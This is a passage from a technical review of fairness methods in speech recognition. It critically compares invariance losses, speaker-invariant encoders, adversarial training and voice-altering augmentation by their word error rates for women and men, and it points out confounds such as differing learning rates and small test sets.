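- An error loss works within each subgroup, separating the recordings that the model gets right from those it gets wrong.

Koudounas and colleagues tested this on intent classification, in which the model identifies what a spoken command asks for, such as turning up the kitchen heating, without transcribing it. They used one English and one Italian dataset, with different speakers for training and testing. A program found the subgroups by searching for combinations of labels on which the model did unusually badly. The labels covered gender, age and accent, as well as background noise, speaking rate and type of command.

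| | English, before | English, after | Italian, before | Italian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 93.4% | 98.8% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| Shortfall of the worst subgroup | 53.2 points | 17.6 points | 47.5 points | 40.2 points |
| Accuracy of the worst subgroup | 40.2% | 81.2% | 28.2% | 39.1% |

Accuracy rose both overall and for the worst subgroup, so this is not levelling down. CLUES also beat an adversarial method that trained the encoder to remove information about whether a recording came from a badly served subgroup. That method left shortfalls of 24.5 points in English and 42.5 in Italian.

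Koudounas and colleagues also tried the losses separately. The task loss is the closest of the three to cross-gender pairing, since it draws together commands with the same meaning whoever gives them. Alone, it left a shortfall of 48.7 points in English and slightly worsened the Italian one, to 49.5. The subgroup loss, which keeps the subgroups distinct, cut the shortfall to 26.6 points in English and 45.4 in Italian when used alone. The task loss's smaller effect is weak evidence against a loss that specifically pairs commands from different groups, because the task loss didn't select for such pairs.

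It is unclear how much of this carries over to gender and WER. Koudounas and colleagues do not report separate results for women and men, and the worst subgroup may have been defined by a type of command or by noise rather than by speaker. The worst subgroup may also have changed after training. Intent classification involves choosing from a fixed list of answers, whereas a speech recogniser has to be able to produce any sentence. Koudounas and colleagues say they plan to extend the method to speech recognition.

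CLUES shows that a model can have more even error rates across groups without hiding group membership. Similarly, one of the text classifiers with the smallest gaps used the protected trait explicitly. CLUES also had considerably better results than FairASR, which raised errors for nearly everyone.

### Encoders built to ignore the speaker

Some researchers make encoders less sensitive to differences between voices because they hope to improve transcription and similar tasks, not because they are studying fairness. They want embeddings that represent the words and little else. If speaker invariance narrows the gender gap, the gap should be smaller with these encoders.

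*ContentVec* (2022) describes an encoder related to HuBERT and includes a check on gender. The researchers converted 100 of the women's recordings from LibriSpeech into men's voices and compared the sequences of sound labels that each encoder assigned to the two versions. The average distance between the versions was 0.165 with HuBERT and 0.118 with ContentVec. ContentVec's distance was still more than 70% of HuBERT's, although the paper interprets the result as showing that the new encoder hardly preserves gender. A change in embeddings also doesn't directly measure a change in errors. In one steering test by Bourrel and colleagues, a probe's prediction changed for nearly every recording, while WER got slightly worse.

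Spin, the method in *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant Clustering* (2023), has a similar aim and uses less than 0.5% of ContentVec's computation. Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) use a contrastive loss in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Content-Centric Speech Representation*. They make two versions of each recording, one with the pitch or speed changed and one with the voice changed, and train the last two layers of HuBERT to represent both alike. This takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

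They compare the WERs of recognisers built on each encoder:

| Encoder | LibriSpeech | TIMIT |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 6.42% | 31.49% |
| HuBERT with Spin | 6.34% | 28.93% |
| HuBERT with Li and colleagues' method | 6.16% | 27.38% |
| ContentVec | 5.70% | 20.49% |

Here speaker-invariant training is associated with fewer errors, particularly on TIMIT, which was not used to adjust the encoder in any of the methods. This is good evidence that making an encoder less sensitive to voices doesn't have to harm recognition, even though the results for SITA on Hmong and for FairASR might suggest otherwise. But ContentVec used far more audio than the others (76,000 hours, compared with 100 for Li and colleagues), which may partly explain its lead.

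The LibriSpeech figures are a weaker test of invariance because the recogniser's input in that benchmark is a weighted sum of all the encoder's layers, and Li and colleagues changed only the last two. Speaker information from the earlier layers could still reach the recogniser. On TIMIT they used only the final layer, and the improvement over HuBERT was larger.

The comparison gives one WER per encoder for all speakers together. A lower overall WER could come with a narrower gender gap, a wider one or no change. Both LibriSpeech and TIMIT label their speakers' gender, so anyone with these recognisers could calculate the gap from existing transcripts.

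### Adversarial training in 2026

The same omission recurs in more recent work on large recognisers. Avram, Antonie and colleagues (2026), in *ROMPAR*, fine-tuned five of them, including Granite Speech and an open model in the style of Whisper, on 14 hours of speeches from the Romanian and Moldovan parliaments. They added classifiers for gender, age and dialect and trained the encoder to make them fail. They ran their detailed comparisons on a recogniser called Parakeet, with a separate language model helping to choose the words:

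| Traits to be hidden | WER, constant adversarial weight | WER, declining weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.75% | 15.75% |
| Gender | 17.30% | 15.40% |
| Gender, age and dialect | 20.15% | 14.88% |

When the adversary's weight was constant, hiding gender added about one and a half points to the WER, and hiding all three traits added more than four. When the weight declined during training, the WER was lower than without an adversary. Avram and colleagues explain that the recogniser can unlearn speaker traits early in training, and later training can focus on transcription.

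Their settings don't quite fit this explanation. Training on 11,912 recordings in batches of 64, with 20 passes through the data, takes about 3,700 steps. By their formula, the weight would fall only from 0.5 to about 0.34, so the adversary would still be strong at the end. It's hard to see why such a small decline would lower the WER from 20.15% to 14.88%. Repeated runs would show how stable the difference is.

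Avram and colleagues state that adversarial training reduces demographic bias, but they give no WERs by gender, age or dialect. The overall WER can't replace these figures, because men supplied two-thirds of the recordings. Adversarial training to hide gender, with a declining weight, lowered the overall WER by 0.35 points. The same drop would occur if WER fell by one point for men and rose by almost one point for women.

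*Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) applies gradient reversal to chatbots that accept audio. The researchers retrain only the encoder, on 4,000 recordings balanced by gender, and add a language-modelling loss so that the chatbot keeps its other abilities. They save a copy every 125 steps and select from those whose accuracy at detecting the speaker's gender has dropped below 60%. This criterion doesn't test whether the chatbot transcribes women and men equally well. The gender classifier receives only an average over the whole recording, so differences that cancel out over time can remain.

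## Training on altered voices

Invariance losses act on an encoder's embeddings. A simpler approach is to alter the training recordings, so that a man's sentence sounds as if a woman had said it, and then train the recogniser on them with the original transcripts. This is a form of data augmentation. It can help when a corpus has too few women, or when the women and men in it say different things.

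### Three ways to change a voice

On average, women's pitch is about 67% higher than men's, and their formants are about 20% higher. The three common techniques change these two properties to different degrees.

Pitch shifting changes how fast the vocal folds seem to vibrate. One method, PSOLA, cuts the waveform into short overlapping pieces, one for each vibration, and puts them back closer together or further apart. It repeats or drops pieces to keep the duration the same. The pieces keep their shape, so the formants stay at the same frequencies. A man's recording raised to a woman's pitch this way still has the resonances of a man's vocal tract.

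Vocal tract length perturbation (VTLP) stretches or compresses the frequency axis without changing the duration of the speech. *Investigation of Data Augmentation Techniques for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2022) gives the formula *Y*(*f*) = *X*(*αf*), where *X* is the original spectrum and *Y* the new one. With *α* = 0.9, a formant at 500 Hz moves to 556 Hz, as if the speaker had a shorter vocal tract.

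*Transfer Learning for Robust Low-Resource Children's Speech ASR* (2022) points out that warping shifts pitch by the same factor as the formants. A warp that raised an average man's formants by the required 20% would raise his pitch only from 120 to 144 Hz. The paper therefore proposes warping the voice source and the vocal tract separately.

Voice conversion replaces the whole voice, including pitch, formants and subtler qualities such as breathiness. One part of the converter turns the recording into a representation of its content, another turns a sample of the target speaker into an embedding of that person's voice, and a third generates new audio from the two. The converter in *Non-Parallel Voice Conversion for ASR Augmentation* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses a pretrained recogniser's encoder for the content.

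Voice conversion normally keeps the speaker's accent. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which non-native Dutch speakers kept their accents after conversion. They also warn that converters alter intonation and speaking rate, which should stay fixed if only gender is meant to change. None of the three techniques changes a speaker's dialect, so none would do much to close a gap caused by dialect.

### How this differs from an invariance loss

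Augmentation changes the speech the recogniser has to transcribe but doesn't directly constrain its embeddings. The encoder can represent a woman's "train" and a man's "train" quite differently, as long as the decoder writes "train" for both. Gender may therefore still be fully readable from the embeddings even when augmentation succeeds. Augmentation also avoids a risk of invariance losses, which can fall when the encoder makes women's embeddings worse.

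In 2021, Sarı and colleagues proposed a method that lies between the two. According to Lin and colleagues, it uses voice conversion to change a speaker's apparent gender, age or education, and penalises the recogniser if its predictions change. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022) lists three versions, which compare the original and converted recordings by their CTC losses, their output probabilities, or the probabilities of the correct characters. All three act on the recogniser's outputs, so the embeddings can still differ. The penalty is also zero when both outputs are equally wrong, so accuracy depends on the ordinary transcription loss.

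### Altered voices in TED talks

Fucci and colleagues tested pitch and formant changes on their TED talks, about 70% of them by men. They trained each recogniser from scratch and altered the recordings during training. Their more successful policy, called Random, works like this:

1. Each time a recording comes up, the program alters it with a probability of 50%. The same recording can therefore appear in several voices over the course of training.
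2. The program picks a female or male target at random, whatever the speaker's gender.
3. It draws a new median pitch, averaging 250 Hz for a female target and 140 Hz for a male one, and scales the speaker's pitch to match.
4. If the target gender differs from the speaker's, it also multiplies the formants by 1.2 (female) or 0.8 (male). Within the same gender, it changes only the pitch.

This raises the share of female-sounding speech from 30% to 40%. The other policy, Opposite, alters voices only across genders, changing 30% of women's recordings and 70% of men's. By Fucci and colleagues' own definitions, 70% of the resulting recordings sound female, since unaltered women make up 21% and altered men 49%. This contradicts their description of the result as perfectly balanced.

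The table shows WERs (%) for both policies, VTLP, and two reduced versions of Random on the two test sets, which contain 27 and 12 talks.

| Training | Women, 27 talks | Men, 27 talks | Gap | Women, 12 talks | Men, 12 talks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered voices | 8.51 | 10.79 | 2.28 | 8.72 | 6.59 | 2.13 |
| VTLP | 8.61 | 11.03 | 2.42 | 9.04 | 7.61 | 1.43 |
| Opposite | 7.70 | 10.59 | 2.89 | 8.40 | 7.02 | 1.38 |
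| Random | 7.67 | 10.50 | 2.83 | 8.10 | 6.62 | 1.48 |
| Random, pitch only | 7.98 | 10.58 | 2.60 | 8.33 | 6.62 | 1.71 |
| Random, pitch only, within gender | 8.46 | 10.86 | 2.40 | 8.33 | 6.97 | 1.36 |

On the 12 talks, Random lowered women's WER by 0.62 points and barely changed men's, shrinking the gap by almost a third. On the 27 talks, it lowered WER for both genders, but women already had the lower WER and improved more, so the gap widened by about half a point. Because the method helps women more than men, it narrows the gap only where women start with the higher WER.

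On the 12 talks, VTLP narrowed the gap slightly more than Random did, while raising WER for both genders. Changing pitch only within each gender produced the narrowest gap, but it made recognition of men worse.

VTLP's poor result is surprising, since *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Speakers Treated for Oral Cancer* (2026) describes it as consistently helpful for typical speech. One possible reason is that Fucci and colleagues applied VTLP to every recording but Random to only half. When they applied Random to every recording, WER on their validation set was 11.21%, compared with 10.89% when they applied it to half.

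The last two rows suggest that Random helped women mostly by changing pitch, which alone accounted for about 63% of the improvement on both test sets. Formant changes accounted for the rest. Fucci and colleagues conclude that moving the pitch into the other gender's range is essential. The results on the 27 talks support this, because women's WER barely improved when the new pitch always stayed within the range of the speaker's own gender. On the 12 talks, however, women's WER was 8.33% whether or not the pitch crossed genders.

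They also conclude that variety matters more than balance, because Random beat the supposedly balanced Opposite policy. But Opposite reversed the imbalance instead of removing it. They did try a truly balanced version, with half of each gender's recordings altered, and its validation WER was higher (11.30% compared with 10.92%).

These results come from few speakers, and apparently from a single training run per setting. The validation WER varied by as much as 0.3 points as the share of altered recordings changed, with no clear pattern. Random's overall improvements on the test sets were only 0.45 and 0.25 points. The improvement for women is more convincing because it was larger and appeared with both policies on both test sets. Fucci and colleagues used a bootstrap and found it statistically significant with Random, but they don't say whether they resampled whole speakers.

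### An all-male synthetic corpus

Later researchers have often used text-to-speech, which generates both the voice and its timing from a written sentence. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues fine-tuned a Hausa recogniser on real and synthetic speech. All the synthetic voices were male because the Bible recordings used to train the synthesisers had only male readers. This could make the recogniser less accurate for women.

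The experiment used 2,845 recordings of men and 1,679 of women from the NaijaVoices corpus, and no speaker appeared in both the training and test data. The two speech synthesisers were YourTTS and XTTS.

| Training speech | Women | Men | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours real | 21.43% | 23.11% | 1.68 |
| 250 real, 250 YourTTS | 22.28% | 23.42% | 1.14 |
| 250 real, 250 XTTS | 22.16% | 23.35% | 1.19 |
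| 100 real, 400 YourTTS | 25.41% | 28.47% | 3.06 |
| 100 real, 400 XTTS | 23.24% | 25.36% | 2.12 |
| 579 real, 993 YourTTS | 21.26% | 22.54% | 1.28 |
| 579 real, 450 XTTS | 21.39% | 23.06% | 1.67 |

Replacing half of the real speech with male synthetic speech raised women's WER slightly more than men's, as expected, but replacing four-fifths raised men's more. The gender of the synthetic voices therefore had no consistent effect on the gap, perhaps because even 100 hours of real speech included enough women.

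The synthetic speech did little to improve accuracy on this test either. With 250 hours of real speech alone, the overall WER was 23.0%, and adding 250 synthetic hours left it between 22.9 and 23.0%. With 100 real hours, adding 400 hours from YourTTS raised it from 24.1 to 27.3%. DeRenzi and colleagues also report that WER on FLEURS was almost 10 points higher for men, but they note that the test set contained only one recording of a man.

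### Older, disordered and children's speech

Gains have been larger for groups that are scarce in training data. *Elderly-Contextual Data Augmentation via Speech Synthesis for Elderly ASR* (2026) adds synthetic speech of sentences that a language model paraphrased to suit older speakers. WER fell from 4.1% to 2.2% on one test set and from 11.6% to 6.1% on another. In a separate comparison on the second test set, using four female and four male synthetic voices gave a WER of 6.9%, compared with 8.2% for eight female voices and 7.8% for eight male voices. These results are not split by speaker gender, so using synthetic voices of only one gender may have harmed only speakers of the other.

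Two studies of dysarthria, in which weak or poorly controlled muscles make speech hard to understand, used synthetic speech and report results by severity. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) trains Whisper medium on equal amounts of real and synthetic speech. The table compares this approach with the best earlier method in the paper.

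| Severity | Earlier method | Whisper with synthetic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 23.3% | 22.2% |
| Moderate to severe | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| Moderate | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Mild | 2.6% | 2.3% |

The comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic speech. Each of the two middle groups also contains only one speaker.

*Fairness in Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025), which uses the same corpus, reports that adding cloned voices cut WER by 45% for the least affected speakers but brought no such improvement for the others. The researchers attribute this to the synthesiser, which was more biased for severely affected voices. The speakers who most need extra training data may therefore get the worst synthetic copies of their voices.

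In *Multimodal LLMs are not all you need for Pediatric Speech Language Pathology*, Fürst, Steindl and Schäfer (2026) studied children with speech disorders and used pitch shifting to reduce a bias against girls. They reported results by gender only for classifying disorders, not for WERs. Their best classifier did slightly better for girls than for boys, but they compared it with language models of a different design, so the pitch shifting may not be the reason.

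Fucci and colleagues' method requires the speaker's gender for every recording, either from a label or guessed from pitch. *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me* (López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues, 2026) used no demographic labels in training. Its techniques included randomly changing the strength of different frequencies, and one technique cut a measure of disparity between the sexes by 40%. But the system only detects a wake-up phrase, and the test included 20 women.

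### Artefacts and biased synthesisers

Altered recordings contain traces of the software that made them. If most of the female-sounding speech in a training set is artificial, the recogniser can learn to rely on those traces, which real women's speech lacks. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All*, cite this risk as a reason to use gender-swapped copies in a contrastive loss instead of training the recogniser to transcribe them. SITA's retrieval results suggest that a contrastive loss may not need gender-swapped copies if real cross-gender pairs are available.

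In *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026), researchers altered the pitch of recordings to see how often AI models made female rather than male associations. The software changed that ratio even when the shift was too small to hear, so they gave the comparison recordings the same negligible shift to ensure that these also contained the software's artefacts. Fucci and colleagues' experiment could use a similar control, in which the program processes each recording but restores its original pitch and formants.

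Voice converters and synthesisers can also be biased. *Voice conversion with limited data and limitless data augmentations* (2022) found that conversion worked better to a male speaker than to a female speaker, although the training data were similar in amount and quality. With so few target voices, the difference could be due to the individual speakers rather than their gender.

Francis, Netzorg and colleagues (2026) tested how well six synthesisers copy voices in *No-Shot Text-to-Speech*, using 14 speakers who identify as other than cisgender and 14 whom they assumed to be mostly cisgender. Listeners rated how closely the copies resembled the original voices, from 0 to 100. XTTS, which ElGhazaly and colleagues also used, scored 43 for the first group and 55 for the second. Three other synthesisers scored higher for the first group than for the second, including F5-TTS, with 75 and 68. The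 groups came from different corpora, so recording conditions may have contributed to the differences. Still, augmenting training data with XTTS might add less gender variety than the choice of target speakers suggests.

Automated scores didn't reliably reflect the difference in listeners' ratings. Two of three standard measures of voice similarity showed no significant difference between the groups for XTTS, and the third gave slightly better scores to the group that listeners had rated lower.

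Several simpler checks can catch other problems if researchers apply them separately to each gender:

- Signal-to-noise ratio. Synthetic speech is often cleaner than real speech. If the female-sounding recordings are clean and the male-sounding ones noisy, the recogniser gets less practice with women in noise. DeRenzi and colleagues added random noise to their synthetic recordings to make the recogniser more robust.
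- Duration. A converted recording should be about as long as the original. For text-to-speech, DeRenzi and colleagues transcribed the audio with an existing recogniser and compared the length of the transcript with that of the intended sentence. This revealed added or missing words and led them to discard about 27% of the XTTS recordings.
- Intelligibility. Researchers can have people rate the recordings or measure a recogniser's WER on them. With one synthesiser, LinaSpeech, Francis and colleagues found a WER of 14.1% for speakers who were not cisgender and 7.2% for the others. Since the recogniser may itself be biased, natural recordings from the same groups are needed for comparison.

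Discarding bad recordings can unbalance the data again. XTTS added fewer words to questions than to statements, so filtering raised the share of questions from 25% to about 40%. DeRenzi and colleagues had to remove more recordings to correct this imbalance. If a synthesiser failed more often on women's voices, the same filter would remove more of the speech meant to help women.

Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that synthetic speech is useful for training. Native speakers rated YourTTS's Hausa as more intelligible than XTTS's (4.5 compared with 3.7 out of 5), but with 400 hours of synthetic speech, the recogniser trained on filtered XTTS speech had the lower WER for both women and men.

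## Four training methods compared on four test sets

SITA trained on cross-gender pairs but didn't report errors by gender, while FairASR reported errors by gender but didn't train on such pairs. ElGhazaly and colleagues did both in 2025, in the study that warns about artefacts in gender-swapped recordings. They fine-tuned Whisper small on Fair-Speech in four ways, one of which uses a contrastive loss to pair a woman's and a man's version of the same sentence. They then measured women's and men's WERs on Fair-Speech and three other corpora.

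In ElGhazaly and colleagues' results, the contrastive method with the heavier contrastive weight narrows the gender gap on Fair-Speech but widens it on the other three corpora, compared with the untouched model. This is less favourable than their abstract, which credits the method with "stable, cross-domain fairness improvements".

### The four methods

The training set has 21,176 voice commands from Fair-Speech, 11,537 by women and 9,639 by men. A separate tenth of the corpus was used to choose settings, and a final tenth was used for testing.

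- Plain fine-tuning uses the training recordings as they are.
- Balanced fine-tuning uses equal numbers of recordings by women and men. Women supplied 54% of the training set, so dropping 1,898 of their recordings, 9% of the total, is enough to balance it.
- Augmented fine-tuning adds gender-swapped copies. The voice-conversion program XTTS-v2 takes the words from one recording and the voice from another, by a Fair-Speech speaker of the other gender.
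- Contrastive fine-tuning uses the swapped copies in a second loss, alongside the usual transcription loss.

The contrastive loss is InfoNCE. For each recording, the positive is its gender-swapped copy, and the negatives are three randomly chosen recordings of other sentences from the same batch. The temperature is 0.1. The training program then minimises

*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*<sub>text</sub> + *α* *L*<sub>contrastive</sub>,

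where *α* is the contrastive weight. ElGhazaly and colleagues report results for weights of 0.05 and 0.2, which makes five fine-tuned models in all.

With three negatives, the encoder only has to match a sentence to its copy among four candidates. If it can't tell them apart, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39. In the earlier worked example of InfoNCE, with the same temperature and number of negatives, the loss was down to 0.07 while the woman's and the man's embeddings were still 53 degrees apart. At a weight of 0.2, that adds only 0.014 to the total loss. The contrastive term may therefore have lost most of its influence long before the embeddings matched. ElGhazaly and colleagues found no measurable gain from more negatives, but they don't report a gender probe, so it is unknown whether the training made the encoder more gender-invariant. They also don't say which layer the embeddings come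 from.

The contrastive method may also be closer to augmentation than ElGhazaly and colleagues suggest. They present it as a way to avoid training directly on synthetic speech, but they list the swapped copies as additional training data for both the augmented and the contrastive models. If the contrastive models also learned to transcribe the copies, they are augmented models with one extra term in the loss.

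### Results on Fair-Speech

| Model | Women | Men | Absolute gap | Ratio of men to women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Whisper small | 7.06% | 15.23% | 8.17 points | 2.16 |
| Plain | 5.22% | 8.39% | 3.17 points | 1.61 |
| Balanced | 5.71% | 10.14% | 4.43 points | 1.78 |
| Augmented | 5.45% | 9.90% | 4.45 points | 1.82 |
| Contrastive, weight 0.05 | 5.24% | 9.31% | 4.07 points | 1.78 |
| Contrastive, weight 0.2 | 5.61% | 10.08% | 4.47 points | 1.80 |

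All five fine-tuned models make fewer errors than the original model for both women and men, so the gap narrowed without recognition getting worse for either group. Plain fine-tuning, which includes no step aimed at gender, narrows the gap most. The contrastive model with a weight of 0.2 has the widest absolute gap of the five, although the balanced and augmented models are within 0.04 points of it.

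Fine-tuning may have helped men more simply because their error rate was higher to begin with. A few men with extremely high error rates may account for much of the gap on this corpus. If so, any training that stops Whisper from failing on their recordings will narrow the gap considerably.

### Results on three other corpora

The out-of-domain tests are LibriSpeech's harder test set, the video calls of EdAcc, and recordings from *CognoSpeak* (Pahar, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a British system for detecting early dementia. Its on-screen agent asks people what they did over the weekend, has them name as many animals as they can in a minute, and shows them a picture to describe. ElGhazaly and colleagues selected 60 participants, balanced by gender and matched for age range. Twenty are cognitively healthy, 20 have mild cognitive impairment and 20 have dementia.

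Each cell below gives women's WER, then men's, in per cent. The figure in brackets is men's WER minus women's, in percentage points.

| Model | EdAcc | LibriSpeech | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Whisper small | 29.11, 31.34 (+2.23) | 7.31, 7.91 (+0.59) | 20.08, 21.14 (+1.06) |
| Plain | 39.06, 40.83 (+1.77) | 12.57, 13.09 (+0.52) | 43.59, 42.23 (−1.36) |
| Balanced | 26.33, 29.13 (+2.80) | 7.95, 8.78 (+0.83) | 16.58, 17.54 (+0.96) |
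| Augmented | 26.80, 29.48 (+2.68) | 8.41, 9.31 (+0.90) | 17.60, 18.65 (+1.05) |
| Contrastive, weight 0.05 | 36.82, 37.67 (+0.85) | 11.18, 12.40 (+1.22) | 46.26, 43.11 (−3.15) |
| Contrastive, weight 0.2 | 26.33, 29.08 (+2.75) | 8.16, 8.98 (+0.82) | 19.27, 20.80 (+1.53) |

With a weight of 0.2, the contrastive model's gap was wider than the untouched model's on all three corpora, by 0.23 points on LibriSpeech, 0.52 on EdAcc and 0.47 on CognoSpeak. The relative gap widened too. On EdAcc, for example, men's WER was 7.7% higher than women's before training and 10.4% higher afterwards. On EdAcc and CognoSpeak, recognition improved for both genders, but more for women, who already had the lower WER. On LibriSpeech, it got worse for both, and more for men.

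The gender gap alone is a poor guide to how well a training method works. Plain fine-tuning narrows the gap slightly on LibriSpeech and EdAcc, but it raises WER for both men and women, by about 5 points on LibriSpeech and 10 on EdAcc. The contrastive model with a weight of 0.05 has the smallest gap on EdAcc, 0.85 points, but it recognises men there considerably worse than the untouched model does. On CognoSpeak, both models more than double the WER, and women become the group with the higher WER.

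Recording length may contribute to these failures. Fair-Speech recordings average about 7 seconds, according to Veliche and colleagues, whereas CognoSpeak answers average about 40 to 75 seconds, depending on the task. A recogniser that adapts strongly to short commands might learn to stop transcribing too early. Separate counts of deletions, insertions and substitutions would show whether this happened, but the study reports only total WERs.

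### The case for the contrastive method

ElGhazaly and colleagues recognise that the absolute gap can mislead, so they also calculate the word error rate reduction for men, who had the higher error rate on every test set before fine-tuning. A positive value means that men's error rate fell after fine-tuning.

| Model | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44.9% | −65.5% | −30.3% | −99.8% |
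| Balanced | 33.4% | −11.1% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Augmented | 35.0% | −17.8% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| Contrastive, weight 0.05 | 38.9% | −56.8% | −20.2% | −104.0% |
| Contrastive, weight 0.2 | 33.8% | −13.5% | 7.2% | 1.6% |

On this measure, the contrastive model with a weight of 0.2 does reasonably well. It has the largest reduction on EdAcc, where men's WER falls from 31.34 to 29.08%, and it degrades out-of-domain performance far less than plain fine-tuning does. People who care most about accuracy for the worse-served group could reasonably prefer it to the untouched model for conversations like those in EdAcc, even though it widens the gender gap there.

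However, this argument supports the contrastive model's accuracy, and the balanced model has the same advantages. Men's WER on EdAcc is 29.13% with the balanced model and 29.08% with the contrastive model, a difference of one word in 2,000. On LibriSpeech and CognoSpeak, the balanced model is more accurate for both genders.

ElGhazaly and colleagues argue that balancing depends on having enough data from each group, and that contrastive pairs could be extended to age or accent while enlarging the training set less than augmentation would. That could matter for a corpus with very few women. But here, balancing loses at most a few hours of recordings, while the contrastive method requires gender labels and a voice converter.

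They also suggest that these methods work better where the initial gap is large, because the gap shrank most on Fair-Speech. But Fair-Speech is also the only one of the four corpora they trained on, so either fact could explain the result. EdAcc had the second-largest initial gap, yet the balanced, augmented and more heavily weighted contrastive models all widened it.

### Two learning rates

The balanced, augmented and more heavily weighted contrastive models have almost the same results except on CognoSpeak, where the contrastive model has the highest WER of the three. Their gender gaps are between 4.43 and 4.47 points on Fair-Speech and between 2.68 and 2.80 on EdAcc. The plain fine-tuned model and the contrastive model with the lighter weight also have similar results to each other, with much higher error rates out of domain.

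These two clusters match the training settings exactly. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's weights. ElGhazaly and colleagues chose it and the batch size separately for each method, based on WER on the development set. The last four columns give the average of women's and men's WERs, in per cent.

| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
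|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 39.9 | 42.9 |
| Contrastive, weight 0.05 | 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 7.3 | 11.8 | 37.2 | 44.7 |
| Balanced | 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 27.7 | 17.1 |
| Augmented | 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 28.1 | 18.1 |
| Contrastive, weight 0.2 | 10⁻⁷ | 32 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 27.7 | 20.0 |

The two models trained at the higher learning rate do better on Fair-Speech and much worse on the other three test sets. The method and the learning rate changed together, so the results can't show that balancing, augmentation or a heavier contrastive weight protects accuracy on out-of-domain speech. A simpler explanation is that a learning rate a hundred times lower left Whisper close to its original state, so it lost less of its ability to transcribe other kinds of speech.

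The higher rate, 10⁻⁵, is the ordinary one, and *Whisper-LM* (2025), which adapts Whisper to languages with few recordings, also uses it for the small model. The lower rate matters especially because many common optimisers take steps of nearly the same size whatever the loss. Zhu (2026), in *A Shared Learning Rate Is Not a Neutral Control*, measured this in language models trained with one such optimiser, AdamW. The gradients differed by a factor of 15.5 between training methods, but the size of the update relative to the learning rate differed by only 2.2%. If ElGhazaly and colleagues used a similar optimiser, plain fine-tuning could move the weights about 200 times as far per pass through the data as balanced fine-tuning, because its learning rate is higher and its smaller batches mean about twice as many steps.

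Experiments on other recognisers show that the learning rate alone can have this kind of effect. In *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three recognisers on Chinese dialects, varying only the learning rate. Two of them were about as accurate on the dialects at 10⁻⁴ as at 10⁻⁵, but lost more accuracy on standard Mandarin at the higher rate. That rate is ten times the highest in the gender study. At 10⁻⁵, one recogniser lost almost no accuracy on Mandarin and the other two lost some, so the harmful range depends on the model. Whisper small may be particularly vulnerable. In *Continual Learning for End-to-End ASR by Averaging Domain Experts* (2023), its English-only version was more prone to catastrophic forgetting (losing earlier abilities during fine-tuning) than the other recogniser tested.

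Choosing a learning rate for each method is normally good practice. Lee, Ko and colleagues compared ten ways of fine-tuning language models in *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) and found that their best results differed by only 1 to 2% once each had a suitable rate. Many published advantages of one method over another may therefore come from testing every method at a rate that suited only some. But choosing rates on a development set drawn from Fair-Speech can't reveal damage on other corpora.

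The choice of learning rates is also puzzling. Balancing changes at most 9% of the training recordings, which hardly seems enough to lower the best learning rate a hundredfold. On the Fair-Speech test set, both models trained at 10⁻⁵ have lower WERs for women and for men than any of the three trained at 10⁻⁷. The higher rate would presumably have done better on the development set for the other methods too, unless it made their training unstable. The study doesn't give the development scores needed to check this.

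Two comparisons use the same learning rate and batch size for both models. The first compares the augmented model with the contrastive model at a weight of 0.2, and the second compares the plain fine-tuned model with the contrastive model at a weight of 0.05. In both, the contrastive model has lower WERs for women and men on LibriSpeech and EdAcc, and higher WERs on Fair-Speech and CognoSpeak. The contrastive term may therefore affect accuracy, though the two comparisons would agree on all four corpora by chance about one time in sixteen.

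The results for the gap are not as consistent. At the lower rate, the contrastive term leaves the gap almost unchanged on Fair-Speech, LibriSpeech and EdAcc and widens it by half a point on CognoSpeak. At the higher rate, it widens the gap on three corpora and narrows it on EdAcc. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because only the contrastive model, not the plain one, had swapped copies.

### How certain are the differences?

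ElGhazaly and colleagues report one WER per gender for each model and test set, without confidence intervals or repeated training runs. The 60 CognoSpeak speakers include about 30 of each gender. Sanabria and colleagues report that EdAcc's test set has 30 two-person conversations, so it probably also has about 60 speakers. LibriSpeech's harder test set has 33 speakers. By the earlier calculation, a test with 30 speakers per gender can detect a 2.2-point change in the gap if the change in WER has a standard deviation of 3 points among speakers. Out of domain, the three models trained at the lower rate each changed the gap by at most 0.6 points.

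The contrastive model's gap could therefore easily have widened by chance, and the balanced model's gap on CognoSpeak could just as easily have narrowed slightly by chance. Outside Fair-Speech, the figures provide no evidence that the contrastive method makes error rates more equal, and not enough to establish that it makes them less equal.

Diagnosis also complicates the gender comparison on CognoSpeak. The 60 speakers are balanced by gender overall, but the study doesn't specify whether each diagnostic group is. Among the first 126 participants Pahar and colleagues analysed, the group with mild cognitive impairment had 31 men and 20 women, and the healthy group had 28 men and 34 women. If the recogniser makes more errors on impaired speech, an imbalance like this would by itself create a gender gap in error rates.

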